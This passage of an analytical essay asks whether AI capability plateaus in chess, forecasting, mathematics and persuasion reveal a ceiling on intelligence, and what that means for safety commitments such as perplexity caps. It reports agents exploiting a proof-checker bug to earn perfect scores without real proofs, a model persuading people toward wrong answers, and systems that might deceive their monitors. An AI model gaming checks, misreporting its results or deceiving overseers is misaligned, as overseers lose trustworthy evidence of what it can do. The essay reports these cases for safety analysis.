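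Alexander's boldest suggestion is that the human range really is vast. Harmful mutations could spread people widely below the best a human brain can do, and even the least able could still be far above a chimpanzee. AI would then need a long time to cross the range. But evolution produced this large increase over apes quickly, which would suggest that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists. AI could therefore progress slowly through the human range and still have a very high ceiling.

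Grace gives another reason why general AI might not repeat the history of chess. Chess programs gained 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware. Grace estimates very roughly, from the weak correlation between brain size and intelligence, that doubling a brain's size would add about 300 points. If AI could use hardware the way brains do, it might cross the human range much faster than chess programs did.

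The time a machine takes to cross the human range is the width of the range divided by the speed of progress, so it doesn't depend on the height of the ceiling. At the historical rate of 38 Elo points a year, crossing 1,500 points takes about 40 years whether the ceiling is 100 points above the best human or 2,000. A programmer can write a perfect noughts-and-crosses player in an afternoon, but it will never play better than an attentive adult. Chess programs took decades to reach Kasparov's level and then kept improving.

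### Limits and bottlenecks in *From AGI to ASI*

Genewein and colleagues discuss the ceiling of general intelligence more directly. They separate fundamental limits, which would bind any superintelligence, from bottlenecks that might stop AI progress earlier. The fundamental limits include the laws of physics, the time that experiments and construction take, incomplete information, and problems that no feasible computation can solve. These limits rule out omnipotence, but Genewein and colleagues say it is hard to tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could do something specific, such as cure ageing. A good approximation may be enough, as it is in chess.

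The bottlenecks correspond closely to the causes of plateaus in narrow domains:

| Bottleneck | Possible way round it | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Too little good training data | Simulations and data that AI systems generate | Method |
| Growth in money, chips and energy can't continue | More efficient systems and higher returns | Method |
| Neural networks are not enough | New designs | Method |
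| Research gets harder | AI systems that do research | Method |
| AI can't form new concepts | Learning from direct interaction with the world | Method |
| Nobody can score superhuman general ability | AI systems that help to build tests | Measurement, then method |
| Governments or companies slow development | Competition between countries and companies | None, a choice |

Any of the seven could flatten progress in many fields at once, though none is a limit of intelligence. The problem of forming new concepts is the clearest example. Genewein and colleagues ask what a modern language model could do if its training data contained only science from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as calculus and electromagnetism. If today's models are similarly confined to existing human concepts, they might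 all level off together in physics, biology and economics. That plateau would come from how developers had trained them, though it would look like a general ceiling.

The scoring problem could also stop progress, because developers need scores to train and select better systems. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered a bug in the automated proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one. Others copied the trick, though some objected and tried to alert the organisers. Because agents could earn a perfect score without proving the conjectures, a higher score was no longer evidence of better mathematics.

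Genewein and colleagues still think AI is unlikely to plateau near human level, at least if one includes groups of AI systems. Developers can copy a digital system exactly, run it faster and share what one copy learns with the rest. They estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Improving computer chips at the historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If AI systems could do that work, little more than a year's growth in effective computing power would be enough to run 18 times as many of them. Copies would help less with errors they all share, as KataGo's training against itself showed.

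Ord also distinguishes limits of intelligence itself from lower ceilings set by resources, computer chips, algorithms or training data. An AI system that improves itself could stop improving at any of these, or earlier because of flaws in its original design. So even if every known system plateaued at once, that would not show which ceiling they had reached.

### General models in late 2026

Results from general models test more directly whether limits on single tasks add up to a general limit. Nearly half of the 60 language-model tests that Akhtar and colleagues studied were saturated. Researchers can still compare models by benchmark stitching, which combines many tests into one scale. Some models have scores on both an old test and a harder new one, which makes it possible to link models that no single test could compare.

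The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines tests in this way. In 2026, two broad capability indexes stayed on their earlier upward trends even though many individual tests had levelled off. Plateaus on many single tasks therefore do not imply a plateau in general ability.

Such indexes can't show how much room is left. Their points have no fixed relation to a maximum, and steady gains can stop abruptly, as they did in Connect Four and Hex. The indexes also depend on harder tests, so if people could no longer write tests that the best models failed, the indexes would flatten whether or not the models were still improving.

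In mathematics, AI systems have proved results that people had not. Genewein and colleagues' examples from 2026 include a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. They also include a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. These results show that existing human knowledge was not a ceiling for AI in mathematics. They don't show how much higher the ceiling is, because a system that proves such theorems could be close to the limit of what any physical reasoner can prove or far from it.

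Mathematics may also be a favourable case. A computer can check a formal proof, so developers can reward a model for every correct one. Ord warns that performance may plateau in fields where no such check exists, even with unlimited computing power.

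## Forecasting, persuasion and other tasks outside closed games

Chess engines and theorem provers work in domains where fixed rules settle every answer, but no such rules determine whether a war will break out or what will persuade a voter. Some writers on AI think that skilled people already forecast and persuade nearly as well as is possible, and that a far more intelligent machine would therefore do little better.

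### The case for low headroom

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that human limitations rarely matter as much in real-world tasks as they do in chess. They add that many tasks have a high "irreducible error", because chance plays a large part in the events themselves, and that people already perform close to that limit. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes the essay's central passage.

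In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes limits of computation, limits of knowledge and limits intrinsic to a task. The journalist Timothy B. Lee relies mainly on limits of knowledge in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. Chess has simple rules and no hidden information, so a program can keep gaining strength by computing more. Lee argues that most important tasks depend at least as much on knowledge, and that people gain new knowledge by slow trial and error. For example, Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials in his search for a light-bulb filament.

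Lee compares AI to a physics student who reaches the frontier of the subject after 20 textbooks and would learn little from another 180. For the same reason, he expects AI performance on many tasks to level off around the human level. He also expects no single system to dominate, because knowing French literature doesn't help anyone design a rocket, and companies and armies keep much of their knowledge private.

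Narayanan and Kapoor describe a task limit, which no amount of work would lift. Lee's is closer to a method limit, because new experiments would lift it, though only as fast as someone can run them. The mathematical results of 2026 count against Lee's claim that existing human knowledge is a barrier. They provide little evidence about trial and error, because mathematics doesn't require laboratory experiments.

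### How chaos limits prediction

The clearest examples of irreducible error come from chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If a measurement is off by δ₀ at the start and errors grow at a rate λ, the forecast is off by δ₀ × e^(λt) after a time t. It stays useful until the error reaches some tolerance Δ, which takes

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀)

When errors grow exponentially at rate λ, measuring ten times as precisely adds ln(10)/λ to the useful life of a forecast, however good the measurements already were. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every day and a half, and that the forecast is useless once they reach 100 times the original measurement error. The forecast then lasts about 10 days. It would last about 15 days if the measurements were ten times as precise, and about 20 if they were a hundred times as precise.

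Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, applied this reasoning to a simplified pinball table in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023). Each time the ball hits a round pin, the error in its predicted position grows about fivefold. An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to about 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, roughly the size of a pin. Nobody can launch a ball with more than atomic precision, so no intelligence can predict its path beyond about 12 bounces. Someone who knew the ball's position to within a millimetre could predict about two bounces, so making the measurement ten million times more precise adds only about ten.

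The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small weather features grow faster than errors in large ones, so each improvement in measurement extends forecasts by less than the one before. For example, if forecasts are useful for 10 days now, and further tenfold improvements add 2.5 days, 1.25 days and so on, they can never be useful for more than 15 days. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang and colleagues used two high-resolution global models to test the limit. They found that reducing the initial errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts of day-to-day weather from about 10 days to as many as 15, and that a limit probably exists even for nearly perfect models and measurements.

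Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged the two-week limit in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*. They took forecasts for 2020 by GraphCast, an AI weather model, and searched for small changes to the starting conditions that would have made each forecast more accurate. The changes cut the average error at 10 days by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days. But finding the changes required knowing how the weather had turned out. When they gave the same starting conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%, which means that many of the changes must have compensated for flaws in GraphCast.

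AI models may also be poorly suited to this test. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found that very small errors grow far too slowly in Pangu-Weather, which makes the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. The limit of roughly two weeks therefore still stands for detailed daily forecasts, although AI models have improved forecasts within it and greatly reduced the computing needed to run them. This is a task limit, and it still allows less detailed predictions, such as whether a season will be unusually warm.

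### Forecasting against human experts

Nobody can calculate a limit like this for elections or wars, but the way researchers score forecasts shows what it would mean to reach one. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If q is the best probability that anyone could give with the available information, a forecaster who says p has an expected score of

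q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

No forecaster can reduce the first term, and the second comes from the forecaster's error. For an event with a 30% chance, even a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21, and one who says 40% expects 0.22. An error of ten percentage points is therefore easy to miss in the score.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported in October 2025 that superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, where lower is better. If 0.070 of the superforecasters' score were irreducible, their probabilities would typically be off by about 10 percentage points, compared with about 23 if only 0.030 were irreducible. The scores alone don't show which is closer to the truth, so they can't confirm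 that people are near the limit.

Models were improving by about 0.016 points a year. Forecasting Research Institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017 points and projected that models would catch up in November 2026, give or take about a year. They had likely caught up by July, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's ranked above them on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability.

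The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of later questions, but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but both points are sound.

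The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids an old baseline by giving the same new questions to a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. For a question that resolves "yes", the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the bots' probability and p is the professionals'. If the bots said 60% and the professionals 75%, the bots would score −22. The scores below come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and the last column converts each average score into a ratio of probabilities.

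| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | Bots' probability for what happened, relative to the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The bots caught up with the professionals within a year of their worst result. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports a spring comparison based on 99 questions, for which Metaculus gives a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The change between spring and summer is too small to distinguish from noise. The best individual professionals still did slightly better than the best individual bots, and took the top four places in the summer.

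Two seasons near zero look like the start of a plateau at the human level, but it is too early to tell. A score against professionals could also stay near zero while both sides improved. de Neufville (2026) notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top forecasters already use AI for research and analysis, so better AI may raise the human score too. Elo ratings can also stay flat when every player in a pool improves together.

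Copying can also produce a plateau near the human level. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for some questions, and Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. A model that only repeats the price cannot be more accurate than the market. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 forecasters on ForecastBench had done worse than the price they were given, and that none had reliably beaten it after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

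*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) reports a similar result over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, and larger models did no better. In the one round with published human forecasts, however, the superforecasters added far more information than the models. This is compatible with Dominus's result, because a forecaster can score no better than the market overall and still know something that would improve the price when combined with it. The superforecasters' result also suggests that the market price was not the ceiling, and that the models' lack of progress on this measure comes from a limit of their methods.

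### How much better forecasts could get

In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander gives 70% odds that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters. Daniel Reeves makes the case against. In a 2010 study he co-wrote on football games and film revenues, prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% to 6%, perhaps because little predictable variation remained.

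Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately keep results uncertain, using salary caps and player drafts to even out the teams. Professional forecasters on Metaculus, who mostly answer geopolitical questions, improve on naive guesses by about 0.13 Brier points, compared with 0.04 for the sports markets. Good forecasters can therefore predict more in geopolitics than in sports, though this doesn't show how much the professionals still miss.

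Alexander's own estimates use a scale on which GPT-4 scores 0, professionals about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. He assumes that AI will improve on the best people by as much as some earlier advance improved on what came before:

| Advance used for comparison | Highest AI score | Average forecast for an event that happens, if the market says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| From simple models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% |
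| From ordinary superforecasters to an elite team | 65 | 56% |
| From the best human chess players to engines | 85 | 62% |

Alexander presents these analogies as rough. The chess comparison assumes that forecasting has as much headroom as chess, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny. All the estimates fall far short of foreknowledge, but even the lowest would be worth a lot of money to a trader.

Current systems also have faults that more work could probably fix. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reports that its agents can't read some web pages, sometimes misapply probability and miss connections that other forecasters make. A year earlier he had doubted that language models could produce insights near the edge of human knowledge, but their solutions to open mathematical problems helped change his mind.

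Less conventional questions remain difficult for AI systems. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the systems did significantly worse about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The experts Alexander consulted thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. Both people and AI systems have underestimated AI progress itself. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and AI went on to solve one before the year ended.

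The forecasting results show that machines can match trained people, but Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that machines wouldn't meaningfully surpass them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says their predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already false or soon will be, but the forecasting prediction has not yet been shown false.

### Persuasion and model size

Gains from model size have levelled off in one form of persuasion. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used 24 language models to write 720 messages about American political issues and tested them on 25,982 people. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or less. Once the researchers accounted for whether a message was coherent and on topic, size made no significant difference.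 The best models already wrote coherent messages nearly every time, so they had little room to improve their coherence.

Conversation leaves more room for improvement. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people. A tenfold increase in training computation moved opinions by about 1.6 more percentage points. Further training aimed at persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. For a model that moved opinions by 8 points, the persuasion training could add about 4 more, as much as increasing computation more than 300-fold. The slow gains from adding computation therefore reflected a limit of that method. The most persuasive models made more factual claims, but more of those claims were wrong.

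*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi et al., 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who were paid to persuade. In an experiment with 1,242 participants, quiz takers earned money for correct answers while a partner tried to talk them into a particular answer, right or wrong. They followed the model about 7.6 percentage points more often than they followed the human persuaders. The model also succeeded more often than the human persuaders when arguing for wrong answers, which cost the quiz takers money.

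This comes close to the case Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, persuading people to act against their own interests. But the human persuaders had no special training, and the quiz takers risked only small sums on questions they were unsure of. A quiz taker who accepts bad advice about a fact may still refuse to hand over a password. These experiments show that ordinary people are not the ceiling for persuasion, but not how a model would compare with a good salesman or confidence trickster. All three also used models that are now old.

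### A small advantage over people

A system that competes with people only has to do better than they do, not reach the ceiling. In a market, even a slight advantage can compound. Suppose a trader makes 1,000 independent bets at even odds, each with a 54% chance of winning. If the trader stakes 8% of their current funds each time, they would typically end up with about 25 times what they started with.

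A founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI forecaster had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Asked whether it could do it again and turn the $2 million into $200 billion, he said no, because it had already taken most of the easy money and rivals with similar systems had entered the market. The market was too small for the growth to continue, even if the forecasts remained as good as before.

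A small advantage also takes many attempts to produce a reliable gain. A system with a 54% chance of winning could easily lose a single contest. Low headroom therefore protects people best when the outcome depends on one unrepeatable event and largely on chance. It protects them much less in trading, advertising or hacking, where a system can try thousands of times and most failures do it little harm.

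### Speed, copies and breadth

Machines can also gain power by answering more questions at the same quality. Astral Codex Ten asked an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecaster consulted 212 sources and put the probability at 7%, which took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system's estimate was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5% to 10%. The machine added little accuracy, but a team of superforecasters would have taken weeks and cost thousands of dollars.

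Speed can improve the answers too. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. Human forecasters often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long. Preseen's agents aren't limited by human patience, and have read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for a question about the Pope's travels.

Averaging the answers of many copies of a system adds little accuracy when the copies make similar errors. If two copies' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging ten copies removes only 18% of the error variance, and averaging a million removes 20%. Adding weaker systems doesn't help either. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08 against the professionals, far below the ten best bots. Copies are more useful when each works on a different question, such as when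 a trading system monitors hundreds of markets at once.

Physical experiments limit how much faster thinking can shorten a project. Researchers at Moderna designed their Covid-19 vaccine in about two days in early 2020, but testing it took most of the year. If design takes 2 days and testing takes 300, designing the vaccine instantly saves less than 1% of the total time. Better judgment could save much more. If one candidate in ten works and each trial takes 300 days, finding a good one takes ten trials on average, or more than eight years. A designer who is right half the time needs two trials on average, or less than two years. Lee is right that trial and error takes time, but how much of it a project needs depends partly on intelligence.

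### Control without prediction

A pinball player who could nudge the ball after every second bounce wouldn't have to predict 12 bounces with atomic precision. If errors grow fivefold with each bounce, the player could keep the ball within a centimetre of its intended path by measuring its position to within 0.4 millimetres, which takes good eyesight and quick reactions. Real players have flippers only at the bottom of the table, however, and can do little between flips. Weather forecasters can measure a storm in detail but can't change its course.

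Another way to handle an unpredictable task is to replace it with one that doesn't require the prediction. An airline that can't forecast next year's fuel price can agree a fixed price with a supplier today. Lee raised a similar problem with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a hypothetical AI system that designs tiny machines to take over the world. Lee thought such machines would need years of trial and error. Bostrom answered that a more intelligent designer could choose a structure that works even if some details are uncertain, much as Lego bricks click into place without careful measurement.

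Bostrom's answer works only if a robust design exists and the designer can recognise it. Engineers use the same strategy when they build a bridge several times stronger than their calculations require, but they know from long experience how steel behaves. In a new field, nobody knows which uncertainties matter until some experiments have failed. Someone would still have to build the machines, and Lee expects people to refuse to help unless they understand what they are making and why. His argument therefore depends on how well AI systems can persuade, pay or deceive people, or use robots instead.

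## How much a plateau should change beliefs and AI safety decisions

A plateau in chess or forecasting is compatible with a low ceiling on general intelligence and with a very high one. How far it should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely it is under one than under the other. Bayes' rule makes this precise. In its odds form, the rule is

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) / P(evidence if it is false)

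The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds by 10, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. So evidence that a hypothesis strongly predicts doesn't change the odds if the rival hypothesis predicts it just as strongly.

### A chess plateau and a broad slowdown

Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives a 30% chance to a low ceiling on general intelligence, slightly above human level, and a 70% chance to a much higher one. The odds of a low ceiling are then 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43.

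This person expects chess ratings to plateau with probability 0.95 if the ceiling is low and 0.90 if it is high, because draws would hide the engines' progress either way. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the odds of a low ceiling to 0.45, a probability of about 31%.

Now suppose that progress slows across many open-ended tasks, such as scientific research and running a business. The slowdown continues after developers try new methods, and it appears on scores that aren't compressed by draws or fixed maximums. If this pattern has a probability of 0.6 if the ceiling is low and 0.1 if it is high, the likelihood ratio is 6. The odds of a low ceiling then rise from 0.43 to 2.57, and the probability rises from 30% to 72%.

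More plateaus like the one in chess would add little evidence. It would take 16 independent plateaus to raise the belief from 30% to just over 50%, and they wouldn't be independent, since many game engines share designs and training methods. Someone who searches fields until they find a flat curve will also find one whether the ceiling is high or low, so the discovery has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

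The 0.1 is the figure most open to dispute, because a shortage of training data, chips or money could slow AI in many fields at once without any low ceiling. Someone who puts the chance of such a slowdown at one in three gets a ratio of 1.8 and ends up at 44%. The belief passes 50% only if that chance is below about 26%.

If the broad slowdown doesn't appear, the ratio is 0.4/0.9 and the belief falls from 30% to 16%. Epoch AI found acceleration on most of its capability measures, but that doesn't justify cutting the belief to 16%. Progress can stay fast until shortly before a ceiling, as it did for the programs that learned Connect Four, so fast progress is only weak evidence about the ceiling's height. If the 30% already took the acceleration into account, lowering it for that reason would count the same evidence twice.

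### Tests that make a plateau more informative

Much of the force of the broad slowdown comes from the checks that went with it. If nobody had tried new methods or looked for compressed scores, the probabilities might be 0.8 and 0.5, and the belief would reach only 41%. Six kinds of test can rule out the ordinary causes of a plateau:

| Test | If improvement reappears | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
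| Enlarge the task, for example with a bigger board or a longer project | The smaller task had run out of headroom | The method may be stuck, or the larger task may be near its ceiling too |
| Give the stronger side a handicap | The ordinary score was hiding progress | There is no hidden progress against that kind of opponent |
| Change the scale | The old scale was compressed | Compression is a less likely cause |
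| Measure the error in the reference answers | Errors in the references hid progress, and better references reveal it | If the system's errors are much larger than the references' errors, the cause lies in the method or the task |
| Change the method | The old method was the limit | If unrelated methods stop at the same level, a task limit becomes more likely |
| Add computing power | The system can still improve, perhaps at a rising cost | The method or the task is the limit, and only a new method can show which |

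The tests take very different amounts of work. Changing the scale may only require reanalysing games that engines have already played. Measuring reference error can mean determining a protein's structure again in a second laboratory. Trying a new method can take years, and if it fails, a different method might still work.

A handicap can also change what a test measures, as when a chess engine gets better at knight odds only by learning how people blunder. Enlarging a task can do the same if the larger version needs different skills. If a program writes excellent functions but can't plan a large software project, its failure on the project doesn't show that it could get better at writing functions.

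A single success in getting past a plateau shows that it wasn't a ceiling, while each failure makes a ceiling only somewhat more likely. Even if every test fails on one task, that is mainly evidence about that task. The likelihood ratio strongly favors a general ceiling only when the same tests fail on many unrelated tasks and a shared shortage of data or computing power doesn't explain the failures.

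### The value of information and the cost of waiting

The value of information is how much a decision improves, on average, when the decision-maker sees the evidence first. It can be positive only if some possible result would change the decision.

Suppose an AI company is deciding whether to build an expensive safeguard for systems far beyond human ability. It will skip the safeguard only if it thinks a low ceiling is more than 50% likely, and it currently puts the probability at 30%. A chess plateau would raise that to 31%. If chess ratings kept rising steeply, the likelihood ratio would be 0.05/0.10 and the probability would fall to 18%. The company builds the safeguard in both cases, so the chess result has no value for this decision. Checking for the broad slowdown does have value, because the company would skip the safeguard if the slowdown appeared, which would raise the probability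 to 72%, and build it if the slowdown didn't appear, which would lower the probability to 16%.

A threshold of 50% makes sense if the two possible mistakes are equally bad. If building an unnecessary safeguard costs C and lacking a necessary one costs L, the company should skip it only when the probability of a low ceiling exceeds

L / (L + C)

If lacking a necessary safeguard is nine times as bad as building an unnecessary one, the threshold is 90%. Even the broad slowdown then has no value for the decision, because 72% is below that threshold. People who agree about every plateau can therefore disagree about safety measures if they weigh the two errors differently.

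If the stakes are equal, we can assign each mistake a loss of 100 points. Building the safeguard now has a 30% chance of being a mistake, so the expected loss is 30 points. If the company could learn immediately whether a broad slowdown was coming, it would skip the safeguard in the 25% of cases with a slowdown and be wrong in 28% of them. It would build the safeguard in the other 75% and be wrong in 16% of them. Its expected loss would then be 19 points, so the information is worth 11 points.

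In practice, the company would have to wait for the evidence. Suppose that takes a year, and the company would lose 20 points by starting a necessary safeguard that late. It could instead begin work now and stop if the slowdown appears, in which case it would waste 20 points of work.

| Plan | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Never build the safeguard | 70 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 31.6 |
| Build it now, whatever happens | 30 |
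| Start now and stop if the slowdown appears | 24 |

Waiting is slightly worse than building immediately, even though the evidence is useful. The company has a 63% chance of finding no slowdown and a high ceiling, in which case it has lost a year. Starting now and reviewing the decision later gives the company most of the benefit of the evidence without that delay.

This result depends on being able to stop. A company can end a research project, but a government may find it hard to repeal a law or close a new agency. If stopping wasted 60 points of work instead of 20, the expected loss from starting and reviewing would be 34, and the company should simply build the safeguard.

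### What different ceilings imply for timing

The case for waiting is strongest if the ceiling is low. Developers would soon have systems close to the most capable possible, so they could test safeguards on those systems instead of guessing what much stronger ones might do. Early rules might also delay useful medicines or software to prevent dangers that can't arise.

A low ceiling wouldn't make AI safe. A system at human level can still help someone break into a power company's computers, and people can run many copies of it at high speed. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year. At a fourfold annual drop, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten. Their examples of work that might become cheap include an AI run that found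 nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them. An attacker could use the same ability to find vulnerabilities to exploit.

Genewein and colleagues expect this spread of cheap cognitive work even if the most advanced systems make no further breakthroughs. They add that costs may fall more slowly where larger models are needed, and that in cyber-defence, cheaper AI would lead both attackers and defenders to use much more of it. Safety commitments about access, security and misuse are therefore urgent even if the ceiling is low, and only measures designed for vastly superhuman systems could reasonably wait.

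Those measures matter most if the ceiling is high, and the best reason to adopt them early is that a late start may be impossible to correct. If a system can already deceive the people who monitor it, they may not learn that their safeguard has failed. But researchers who design safeguards today have never seen the systems they are trying to control, and they might do better work in two years, with stronger AI tools and real examples of failure. That is a good reason to wait before settling the details of a safeguard, but a weak reason to delay the research those details will depend on.

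A high ceiling also doesn't mean that AI will approach it quickly. AI could reach a low ceiling next year, but may not reach a high one for decades if every further gain takes ten times as much computing power. The speed of progress over the next few years often matters more for the timing of a commitment than the height of the ceiling.

When nobody knows the ceiling, a developer can make an if-then commitment, which is a promise to adopt particular safeguards if its systems reach a particular capability. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy notes that this approach suits people with a wide range of beliefs about AI progress. People who expect a low ceiling give up little by agreeing, because they think the capability will never be reached, and people who expect a high one get the safeguards if it is.

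The trigger has to come early enough to leave time to build the safeguard. If the safeguard takes 18 months to build and the dangerous capability usually follows the trigger by six months, the company must start building a year before the trigger or stop development until the safeguard is ready. If-then commitments also depend on accurate evaluations, as Open Philanthropy points out. If the score that sets off the trigger plateaus, a company could believe it has years to prepare when it doesn't.

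### Perplexity as a limit

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a commitment of this kind on 30 November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. The proposal doesn't say where that limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

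Altman and Brockman favour perplexity as a shared measure, which they call the "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity is the exponential of the pretraining loss, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other. A developer would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until the safeguards were ready.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected that pretraining loss misses what models learn afterwards. His comparison of four OpenAI models uses losses that OpenAI published and scores from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

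| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capability but no upper bound. A very low loss is therefore good evidence that a model is capable, but a loss high enough to be allowed is poor evidence that it isn't.

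The same flaw can create a false plateau. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) points out that the loss of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because most of the progress in that period came from later stages of training and from reasoning. OpenAI also tested the models on a small amount of text, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the loss curve is partly a measurement artefact, though thezvi doubts it.

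AI can also reach a limit based on a plateau much sooner than the limit's designers expect. At the pace of 2022 to 2025, a drop of 0.10 in OpenAI's loss would have taken about four and a half years. At the pace Cotra and colleagues found after February 2026, it takes less than eight months. A safeguard that needed two years to build would have been ready in time at the old pace, but more than a year late at the new one.

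Companies could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any text containing the letter, so its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones could work. For example, a company could train a model to give a probability of one in a million to a harmless symbol that makes up 1% of the test text. This would raise the average loss by about 0.13, more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

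Kaplan's remaining objection is that if such a limit stopped companies from improving pretraining, they would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce behaviour that people don't intend. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit could therefore slow the kind of progress being measured while making the resulting models less safe.

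Ivanov infers from downloadable models that capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress, if leading models behave the same way. That would still be a large effect. But Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would keep discovering training methods they weren't allowed to use. If the limit loosened or someone stole the methods, capabilities could jump. To an outsider, the years under the limit would look like a plateau, even though the technology had kept improving.

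Pachocki, who first proposed the measure at OpenAI, wanted limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so Kaplan's example refutes only a limit based on loss alone. He had already acknowledged four problems with the measure, which Larsen and colleagues list: comparing companies, connecting the number to practical tests, counting progress after pretraining, and not knowing how low loss can go.

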